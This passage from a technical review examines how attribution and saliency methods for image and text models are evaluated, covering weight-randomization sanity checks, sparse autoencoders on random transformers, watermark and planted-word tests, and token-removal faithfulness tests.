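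The result of a randomization test can depend heavily on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a small medical classifier, a vision transformer that produces its own map of important patches. After full randomization, the top tenth of the patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the order of the patches was slightly reversed. The cosine similarity between the maps was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the method had clearly failed the test. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the highest entries of one are the lowest of the other. Integrated Gradients, whose scores can be negative, had a cosine similarity of 0.628 on the same network.

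### What a pass or a failure shows

If randomizing some of a network's layers changes its output but leaves an image's attribution map nearly the same, the map does not reflect what those layers had learned, and a developer cannot use it to find a fault in them. This conclusion holds only if the similarity has no other explanation. Testing images with two objects, using signed scores and measuring the overlap of the top-scoring pixels all help to rule out other explanations.

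The conclusion also applies only to the layers that were randomized. For example, guided backpropagation fails the test when the last layers are randomized but not when the early ones are.

Passing the weight test shows only that the weights affect the map. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. If two methods pass, the one whose maps change more doesn't necessarily explain the model better.

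A map that fails the label test does not show how the network connects images with their labels. Maps from the true-label and random-label networks will probably share some detail anyway, because a network that memorizes random labels may learn early filters much like those of a normally trained one. A pass is harder to interpret, since two networks trained on the same true labels from different starting weights may also produce different maps. A difference between the true-label and random-label maps is evidence of the labels' effect only if it is larger than the difference between the maps of two such networks.

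## Language models with randomized weights

After the image experiments, two papers from 2021 ran randomization tests of token attribution on text classifiers and reached opposite conclusions. No such test on models that generate text seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so the closest recent evidence comes from other interpretability tools.

### Text classifiers

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* tests Integrated Gradients on a BERT model fine-tuned to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. It randomizes the model's layers from the top down, with ten random draws per layer, and compares the resulting scores with the original ones. The median cosine similarity was close to zero, with or without multiplication by the input. Rank correlations varied more but also had a median near zero. Training on shuffled labels changed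 the highlighted words too.

They concluded that attribution is more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. Their explanation is that embeddings have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and that positive and negative entries cancel when software sums them into one score per token.

Using cosine similarity for text and SSIM for images weakens the comparison between them. With signed rank correlation, the similarity fell to about zero for images as well. Cosine similarity also depends on sign, so it can be low even when the absolute values of the scores are similar.

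Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, reached a more worrying result. They used four datasets (financial headlines, two sets of film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession) and four pre-trained encoders from the BERT family, which gave 16 classifiers. They compared each classifier with a second one trained from a different random start, and with an "untrained" one. The measure was the Jaccard similarity of the top quarter of tokens, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. These are the averages over the 16 cases:

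| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

A Jaccard similarity of 69% means that two lists of equal length share about 82% of their tokens. Two random lists would have a similarity of about 14%. For the plain gradient, a trained classifier's explanation resembled that of an untrained classifier as closely as that of a second trained one.

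But Zafar and colleagues randomized only the fully connected layers on top of the encoder. The untrained classifier had the same encoder as the trained one, while the second trained classifier could differ in up to two encoder layers. On single sentences from film reviews, enough learning remained for the untrained classifier built on DistilRoBERTa to be right 80% of the time. The one built on BERT was right 21% of the time, which is also far from the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes of similar size. It separates the classes well but swaps their labels.

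A short calculation suggests why the gradient hardly changed. Let $v$ be the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the encoder's averaged output, and let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to token $i$'s embedding. Zafar and colleagues scored each token by the norm $\lVert J_i^{\top}v\rVert$. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

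$$\mathbb E\,\lVert J_i^{\top}v\rVert^2=\sigma^2\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$. The randomized layers affect only $v$, so the expected ranking depends on how strongly each token affects the encoder's output in general. Taking the norm also discards the sign, which could have shown that the classes had swapped.

KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by replacing many different subsets of tokens, distinguished the classifiers much better. Its 29% average includes one outlier of 85%, from a RoBERTa classifier whose untrained version almost never changed its prediction. Without that outlier, the average is 25%.

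Zafar and colleagues also counted it as a failure that the methods could predict the behaviour of untrained classifiers. On untrained BERT, for example, deleting tokens in KernelSHAP's order changed the prediction after 26% of them were gone, compared with 49% for a random order. But a faithful method should do this, since a random network also responds more to some tokens than to others. The result does support their narrower recommendation to report such scores for an untrained model as well, because a good score does not show that the explanation reflects anything learned.

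Results from a single random draw of weights can be misleading. *More Than Words* (2021) reports an untrained classifier that was almost as accurate as the trained one on a two-class dataset, but five other random draws gave accuracies of 6%, 28%, 49%, 29% and 71%.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) had already proposed a more demanding test. The test compares pairs of models with the same architecture, some trained from different seeds and some with random weights, and checks whether their explanations differ more when their internal computations differ more. A method therefore cannot pass just by giving very different explanations for different models.

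### Attribution in models that generate text

Recent work on generative models has relied on tests other than weight randomization. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, evaluated gradient-based attribution on six large language models by removing tokens. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, and checked whether the methods attributed a verb's form to its subject. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) is closer to a randomization test. It applies relevance propagation to 200 fine-tuned copies of a text classifier that differ only in their random seed, but all 200 are trained and none generates text. Such a collection could still show how much attributions vary between trained models, which is the baseline needed for a comparison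 with random weights.

A randomization test would be especially useful for AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation adapted to transformers. The proof that relevance maps converge does not settle how AttnLRP would do on this test, because its rule for linear layers keeps negative shares, as LRP-z does. Arras, Puri and colleagues show that AttnLRP is equivalent to a modified form of gradient × input, so computing its scores involves multiplying by the embedding. Nobody seems to have measured how much this multiplication contributes to a generative model's attributions.

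Passing the test would still leave another problem open. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, showed that AttnLRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. When two numbers are multiplied, AttnLRP gives each of them half the relevance. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24, the scores depend on the grouping:

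| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

They confirmed this with two small attention networks that had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their Integrated Gradients scores were identical. Any change in the scores counts as a good sign in a randomization test, so the test would not reveal this fault.

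*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that trained language models have similar attention patterns, meaning that they combine information from their context in similar ways. This similarity almost disappeared when the experimenters randomized one model's weights or shuffled the order of its layers. The patterns therefore depend on training, but like attention weights, they are not computed for a particular output.

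### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger comparison with a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, called latents, chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept the model uses.

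Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated this for three random versions of each model:

- They replaced every weight matrix, including the embeddings, with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
- They did the same but kept the trained input and output embeddings.
- They used Pythia's published starting weights, from before any training.

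As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, using a new random vector as the embedding each time a token occurred.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and used a language model to score them. For each latent, the language model first read texts that activated the latent and wrote a description of what they had in common. Then, given texts with some tokens marked, it used the description to judge which markings were correct. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

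For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, while the control was near 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained model narrowed as model size increased. The trained and random models were also closer to each other than to the control on measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations.

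Latents from the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained models, the later layers had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. One latent from layer 20 of a fully randomized model responded only to the string "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as representing a more abstract concept, people or entities with authority over something.

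Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve structure already present in text. Suppose an embedding is $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists many possible features, few of them active at once, and $D$ packs them into a shorter vector. After multiplication by random weights $W$, the result is

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

A language model with randomized weights still carries the sparse features of its input, packed in a different way, so researchers can look for them with a sparse autoencoder. In toy experiments, random networks with a ReLU even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues left open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

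The experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that a latent reflects learned computation. A description such as "responds to the word *trainers*" may be correct even for a random network. Heap and colleagues note that the experiment does not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. It also did not test token attribution, since the autoencoder describes activations at one layer, without a chosen output, and the experimenters trained a new one for each network. The result is still relevant to attribution because information about which words were in the input can persist through many random layers, so a method that reads activations can return striking words from a network that has learned nothing.

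### The random network as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test based on this kind of comparison. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of statistical tests it ran.

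The proposal is to apply the complete method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the trained network's score and $T_b$ the score of random network $b$. The empirical p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where # counts the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The added ones count the trained network itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

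For example, suppose a researcher has 100 sentences like "The key to the cabinets is", each ten tokens long. An attribution method gives its highest score to the true subject in 62 of them when applied to a trained language model. Choosing tokens at random would find the subject in about 10, so 62 looks impressive. The researcher then applies the method to nine networks with random weights, and it finds the subject in 41, 44, 47, 48, 50, 52, 55, 58 and 66 sentences. One of the nine reaches 62, so

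$$\hat p=\frac{1+1}{9+1}=0.2$$

The trained model's result is not unusual for a random network, so the method may just favour nouns or early positions. If the trained model had scored 75, the p-value would be 0.1, the lowest possible with nine random networks. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks.

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random networks only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but knowing the word already provides much of it.

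For attribution, the paper suggests using the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions as the score. But a faithful method should predict those effects in random networks too, so it could get a large p-value even if nothing is wrong with it. A better score is how well the method finds the subject, because we expect a model to depend on the subject only if it has been trained.

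Shuffling the data cannot replace a comparison with random networks. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, found that every smooth concept easily passed a test based on shuffling values across space, because shuffling destroys smoothness. It instead used five untrained networks and others trained on different equations, and required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of their scores. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, also separates the two kinds of comparison. Random-weight models show whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout.

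### Which weights to randomize

Each choice of weights leaves different information in the network:

| What the experimenter randomizes | What remains |
|---|---|
| Only the classification layers | A trained encoder, often with the classes already separated |
| All layers except the embeddings | What training has stored about each word |
| All layers and the embeddings | Which positions contain the same token |
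| The embedding at every occurrence | Trained layers, but no consistent word identity |

Trained embeddings can contain a lot of information on their own. In another experiment from *Dead Salmons*, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance ($R^2$), and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did significantly better, so training the layers had helped. But someone who compared those results only with guessing would have attributed to the layers information that was already in the embeddings.

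Randomizing the embeddings too removes this information and most differences in embedding length. If all entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same variance, the length of a 768-entry embedding, the size used in BERT, varies by only about 2.6%. If token scores stay similar with the trained embeddings but not with random ones, the trained embeddings are probably the cause of the similarity.

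Papers need to state exactly which weights they replaced, because "full randomization" may leave trained parts in place. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the vision transformer kept its trained normalization layers, position embeddings and the weights that produce queries, keys and values for attention. Those weights may partly explain the similarity that remained between its maps. The same choice in a language model would leave much of its learned attention intact.

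## Tests with a known, planted cause

A test with a planted cause can show that an explanation is right, which randomization tests cannot do. The planted feature, such as a watermark, must be the only one that gives the right answer, and the model must use it. The attribution scores should then point to that feature. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, which added shapes to digits, were a simple version of this test.

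### Confirming that the model uses the feature

A model may ignore a planted feature even if the feature predicts the label perfectly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell dogs from birds, with a different background for each class. The classifier did well when shown only the backgrounds, so they treated the background as the correct explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well when shown only the animals. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right, but it would have counted as an error under the test.

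Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the original picture uninformative. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a watermark only to the images whose new label is positive. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$, which is 50% when $r=0.5$. With 200 test images, the probability of getting 190 or more right by guessing is below $10^{-43}$, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

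The correct region must also include places where a watermark is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative whenever that edge is blank. For a negative image, a correct attribution would then highlight the blank top edge.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 classifiers, each on two similar bird species and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. They examined the 70% of classifiers that exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map would put nearly all of its score in the altered region, while a random map would put in a share equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image. No method was consistently close to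 100%, and the maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

If $r$ is above 0.5, the bird is informative too, so the credit has to be divided between the two causes. Zhou and colleagues divide it using Shapley values. For example, take $r=0.8$ and a classifier that is always right when it sees the watermark. The bird alone gives at most 80% accuracy, 30 points above guessing. If we add the bird first, it contributes 30 points and the watermark contributes 20. If we add the watermark first, it contributes all 50. The watermark's average contribution is 35 of the 50 points, so it should get at least 70% of the score. In general, its minimum share is $1.5-r$. SHAP scores followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

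### The same watermark in models that do not need it

A high attribution score on a watermark is convincing evidence that a model relies on it only if the score is lower for a model that does not. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made this comparison with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of convolutional networks on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. For a second group, half of each class had the watermark, so it was uncorrelated with the label. They trained a third group on images without the watermark.

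The first group did use the watermark. Its AUROC was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The second group scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, so a uniform map scores 1. In all three groups of networks, the ratio was about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for the same images without it. Across five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this ratio. Whether the network was in the first or second group explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter that doesn't use a network behaved much like the attribution methods.

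They then reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had values near 0 and dark ones near 1. This left the picture and its edges intact, but the watermark, which brightens the image, now lowered the scores from LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over random baselines). The scores from Integrated Gradients also fell in the first two groups. Multiplication by the input would produce this reversal. DeconvNet and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as the edge filter did, so edges seem to matter more than pixel values for these two methods.

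Some of the scores in the other two groups may be legitimate. A network from the second group could use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath. The unfamiliar watermark did affect the third group's predictions, since AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on test data where the watermark was mostly on dogs. The comparison between the first two groups is harder to dismiss, because those networks depended on the watermark to very different degrees. However, Clark and colleagues used absolute values, and signed scores might have separated these two groups better.

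### Gradients that show where the answer could have been

An attribution map can highlight the wrong place for reasons other than edges and brightness. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other always contains a square crossed by two diagonals. The order of the blocks is random.

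A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the square left almost every prediction unchanged, which confirms that the networks did not need it. A map with no information would divide its score equally between the blocks, and the plain gradient highlighted both.

In a control experiment where the digit was always on top, the gradient highlighted the digit and mostly did not highlight the square, although the square's sharp lines were the same as before. The lines alone therefore can't explain why the gradient highlighted the square earlier. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage.

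They proved a version of this for simpler data. In one case there are ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and all the others are 0. They showed that a very wide network with one hidden layer can fit such data with the largest possible margin and still have gradients of equal size at all five positions. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern. If the third input is the one that gives the label, the scores are as follows:

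| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Inputs 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient gives the deciding input one fifth of the total, compared with one tenth for a uniform map. The gradient is correct, since a small change to any of the first five inputs would change the output, but it does not show which of them produced this answer. Gradient × input does show this, because the other values are zero. It would not have that advantage on BlockMNIST, where the lines of the square have nonzero pixels.

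The failure also depends on how the network was trained. When Shah and colleagues trained the same kinds of network to resist small adversarial perturbations, the gradient highlighted only the digit. Testing a method on one network therefore does not show whether it will work on another.

### More favourable results

Arras and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about attribution methods using questions about computer-generated scenes. Each picture contains three to ten objects on a grey surface, and a typical simple question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The correct region is the object the question asks about. All the objects stand out from the background, so visual salience alone cannot identify the right one.

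The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives the average share of each map's total score that fell on the target object and on all objects combined. The first two rows are estimates based on the objects' average sizes.

| | Target object | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform map | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Map that covers every object equally | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Relevance propagation, mainly with the $z^+$ rule | 0.85 | 0.96 |
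| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule did badly in the randomization tests, but here they score well above a picture of the objects. Arras and colleagues see this as contradicting the earlier findings, but the two kinds of test measure different things. The question enters the network before its last layers and changes which units are active, and both methods use those activations in the backward pass. They can therefore select the sphere without using any information about the chosen answer. A map that highlighted only the sphere would get a perfect score here even if it were identical for "metal" and "rubber", but it would fail a test that changed the output being explained.

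The confirmation is also less direct than in the watermark experiments, because the network could in principle have used a shadow or a neighbouring object. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object, and the scores hardly changed. When the network wrongly gave "brown" as the colour of a yellow rubber ball, no method assigned the ball an appreciable score. The maps instead highlighted a small brown cylinder, which would explain the mistake.

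These scores are close to the best that each method can do, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings using the same benchmark. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but 0.27 with a black one. They also tried ten ways to combine the three colour channels, and the best ones for this measure squared the scores. Squaring concentrates a map on its highest-scoring pixels. If two pixels score 3 and 1, the first has 75% of the total, and squaring raises its share to 90%. On a second measure, which ranks the pixels and is less affected by this, relevance propagation scored 0.72, Integrated Gradients 0.53 and the plain gradient 0.34. Someone explaining an ordinary model doesn't know the correct explanation in advance, so they can't use it to choose these settings.

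In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each one through the convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own classifier at the end. Only one photograph is then connected to the output being explained, so any score on the other three is wrong. A uniform map would put 25% of its score on the connected photograph. The gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all put close to 100% there.

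That result follows almost directly from the design. A backward pass cannot reach pixels that have no connection to the output, so a method that copied the connected photograph would also get a perfect score. The test does expose a fault in Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over the whole grid. When two of the photographs showed the same class, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have affected the output.

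Rao and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, in which all four photographs are connected to the output. Gradient-based scores for the input pixels were nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps helped a great deal, which suggests that noise had been hiding some of the information. The correct answer is less certain in this version, because if two photographs show different breeds of dog, the features of one may raise the score of the other.

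The favourable results therefore show that several methods can find the relevant object or exclude pixels that could not have mattered. Clark and colleagues asked whether a score shows how much a network relies on a visible feature, which is closer to what a developer looking for a shortcut needs to know.

### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues planted a cause in text by giving 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They trained a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, with an attention layer that weighs the words before the final decision. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Correct attributions would therefore have given the articles nearly all of the attention, but they received 10.3%, averaged over 11 training runs, and made up 7.9% of the words.

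In a harder version, the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label, while those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random. One trained network put all its attention on the informative articles. Over 11 runs, however, those articles received an average of only 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so the first result was mostly luck. The recurrent layers may be part of the reason, because they can add information about a "the" to the vector of the word after it, such as "beer", before the attention layer weighs that word.

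Bastings and colleagues used their planted tokens to compare four classes of attribution methods on several kinds of shortcut, in both BERT and an LSTM, a common recurrent network. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. The best choice therefore depends on the model and the shortcut.

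For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method before using it to explain the model of interest. The developer trains a similar model that must use a known feature and checks that the method finds it. The results of Clark and colleagues suggest adding a second model that receives the same feature in its input but does not need it.

### Supporting an answer and causing it

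Many recent tests on language models use a different standard of correctness. They give the model some documents and a question, and count an attribution as correct if it points to the passage that supports the answer, even though the model may not have used that passage. For example, a prompt might ask when the Titanic sank and include a passage with the year 1912. The model may have learned the date in training and could give the same answer without the passage. A program that searches the prompt for "1912" would find the passage whether or not the model used it, and the test would count its attribution as correct.

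Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, propose a method that is close to such a search. For every token in the documents, it stores a vector that represents the text leading up to that token. To explain a token $\hat y$ in the answer, it computes a vector for the question and the answer so far, and finds the stored tokens with the most similar lead-ups. It then computes Shapley values for the function

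$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the nearest token in } S \text{ is identical to } \hat y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $S$ is any subset of the stored tokens. A token can earn a positive score only if it is identical to the one in the answer. If a document says "doctor" and leads the model to write "physician", the word "doctor" gets no credit. The function $v$ also does not measure whether the model would have answered differently without the document. The model under explanation can affect the scores only through the vectors, and the paper describes their source both as an embedding model and as the language model's hidden states.

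In two of the benchmarks, QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular, the dataset supplies an answer, and people had marked which passage supports certain words in it. When used with Llama 3, TokenShapley chose the marked passage in 92.5% of cases on QuoteSum and 82.2% on Verifiability-Granular. A rival method that compares Llama's hidden states scored 83.9% and 70.8%. On Verifiability-Granular, a general-purpose text-embedding model with no access to Llama scored 70.1%, almost the same as the hidden-state method. These results are useful for checking whether an answer is true, but they are not evidence about how Llama would have produced it.

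A third benchmark, KV Retrieval, comes closer to a planted cause in a generative model. The prompt is a long list of random keys and values, and the model has to return the value for one key. The model cannot have learned the value in training, so a correct answer has to come from the list. TokenShapley found the right entry every time. But Xiao and colleagues point out that an exact match would also score 100%, so the benchmark cannot distinguish an explanation of the model from a text search. It could do so only if the prompt also contained the same value in places that the model has no reason to use.

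The ranking changed when the test involved the model's behaviour. On news summaries, Xiao and colleagues deleted the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of Llama's summary fell. It fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite. ContextCite learns its scores by removing random sets of sentences, so it is well suited to this measure.

### Finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out

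The experimenter in a planted-cause test knows where to look, but a developer usually does not. In a study in the *Debugging Tests* paper, people used attribution maps to judge whether a classifier was fit for use. They failed to identify the defective classifiers from the maps and relied mainly on the predictions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other co-authors planted flaws that the user would not know about. The explanations were ineffective at revealing these flaws, especially those that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted flaw when it did not. This error is expected if salience drives the scores, and it could lead a developer to repair a model that has nothing wrong with it.

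Other researchers planted small triggers in images and compared 16 attribution methods with a map of the trigger's true position. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all but one almost always did worse than a blank map. A blank map is hard to beat when the trigger is small. If the trigger covers 4% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map that scores the trigger at 1 and everything else at 0.05 shows the trigger clearly, but its error is 0.048.

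A more basic objection is that attributions describe only the inputs a developer already has. Someone looking through a model's mistakes on test data might notice the same watermark without any maps, and a fair study would need a group that did this. Even a perfectly faithful map of an ordinary photograph cannot show how the model will react to a trigger that is absent from the photograph.

In at least one case, attributions helped people discover something new. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) showed people which tokens most affected a text classifier's decision, and the people used this to rewrite passages until the classifier made a mistake. They searched only for small variations on existing passages, and the work took a lot of effort and was hard to scale up. But the attributions did not have to be entirely right, because running the classifier on each rewritten passage showed immediately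 whether the change had worked.

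## Tests that remove or replace tokens

If a token contributed to an answer, removing it should make the answer less likely. Developers can test this on ordinary prompts with an existing model, whereas tests with a planted cause require a simple cause and a model trained on it. Binder and colleagues applied the same idea to photographs by blurring the top-ranked patches, and researchers also apply it to the steps in an agent's history.

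### The procedure

For a language model, the test has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt $x$ and fix its response $r$.
2. Compute an attribution score for each prompt token and rank the tokens.
3. Remove the $k$ highest-ranked tokens, $T_k$, and compute the log-probability $S$ of the same response.
4. Record the drop, $S(x)-S(x\setminus T_k)$.
5. Repeat this for several values of $k$, and compare the drops with those from removing $k$ random tokens.

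A retention test instead keeps only the top $k$ tokens and records the drop $S(x)-S(T_k)$, where a small drop is good. Researchers often call the removal result comprehensiveness and the retention result sufficiency. The two can conflict, for example when a prompt states a fact twice. Removing one statement may change nothing, although either statement is enough to produce the answer.

Beating random removal is a low bar. Take the prompt "The key to the cabinets", which has five tokens, and a model that continues it with "are". Suppose that removing each token lowers the log-probability of "are" by these invented amounts, and that the drops add up when several tokens are removed:

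| | The | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in log-probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

A perfect attribution method ranks the tokens by these drops, so it starts with "cabinets", "to" and "key". A ranking by rarity, which doesn't use the model, starts with "cabinets", "key" and "to". The removal test gives these results:

| Ranking | Drop, k = 1 | Drop, k = 2 | Drop, k = 3 | Average |
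|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.37 |
| Rarity | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.33 |
| Random (expected) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.20 |

Ranking tokens by rarity achieves 97% of the attribution method's advantage over random removal. It also does nearly as well as the attribution method on the retention test. Keeping only two tokens worsens the result by 0.6 with the attribution ranking, 0.7 with the rarity ranking and 1.8 with a random one.

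A second model could distinguish the two rankings. Suppose it correctly writes "is", and removing "key" lowers its score for "is" by 2.0, while removing "cabinets" lowers it by 0.3. The rarity ranking still puts "cabinets" first, so the first removal lowers the score by only 0.3. But rare words often do matter, so an average over many prompts can hide such cases. In the comparison by Abbasi and colleagues, removing the tokens with the longest embedding vectors from film reviews lowered Llama 2's confidence more than removing the tokens with the highest gradient × input scores.

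### Prompts with holes

The test's main flaw is that removing tokens makes the prompt unlike the model's training text, so the drop may come from that mismatch rather than from the lost evidence.

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often removal produces such unfamiliar text. They computed how improbable 200 original film-review sentences were to a model, and set a threshold that only 1% of these sentences exceeded. Then they removed between 10% and 50% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and counted how many edited sentences exceeded the threshold. These are the results for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small language model:

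| How the tokens were removed | Ranked by gradient norm | Ranked by occlusion | Ranked by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Replaced with an "unknown" token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Hidden from attention | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 1.4–8.3% | 1.3–10.9% | 1.7–6.4% |

Another problem is that a method can get a larger drop by selecting tokens whose removal breaks the sentence. In the first row, deleting the tokens that KernelSHAP ranked highest produced strange text four times as often as deleting those with the largest gradients.

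For a version of Gemma fine-tuned to classify the reviews, at most 2.3% of the edited sentences exceeded the threshold, whichever method removed the tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret this as fine-tuned models tolerating such edits. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model worse at recognising unusual text, so the figures may be low partly because the detector is less sensitive.

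### Retraining on the damaged inputs

An early remedy was to train a new model on inputs altered in the same way as the test inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced such a test for image classifiers, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images. Lower accuracy in the new network indicated a better ranking.

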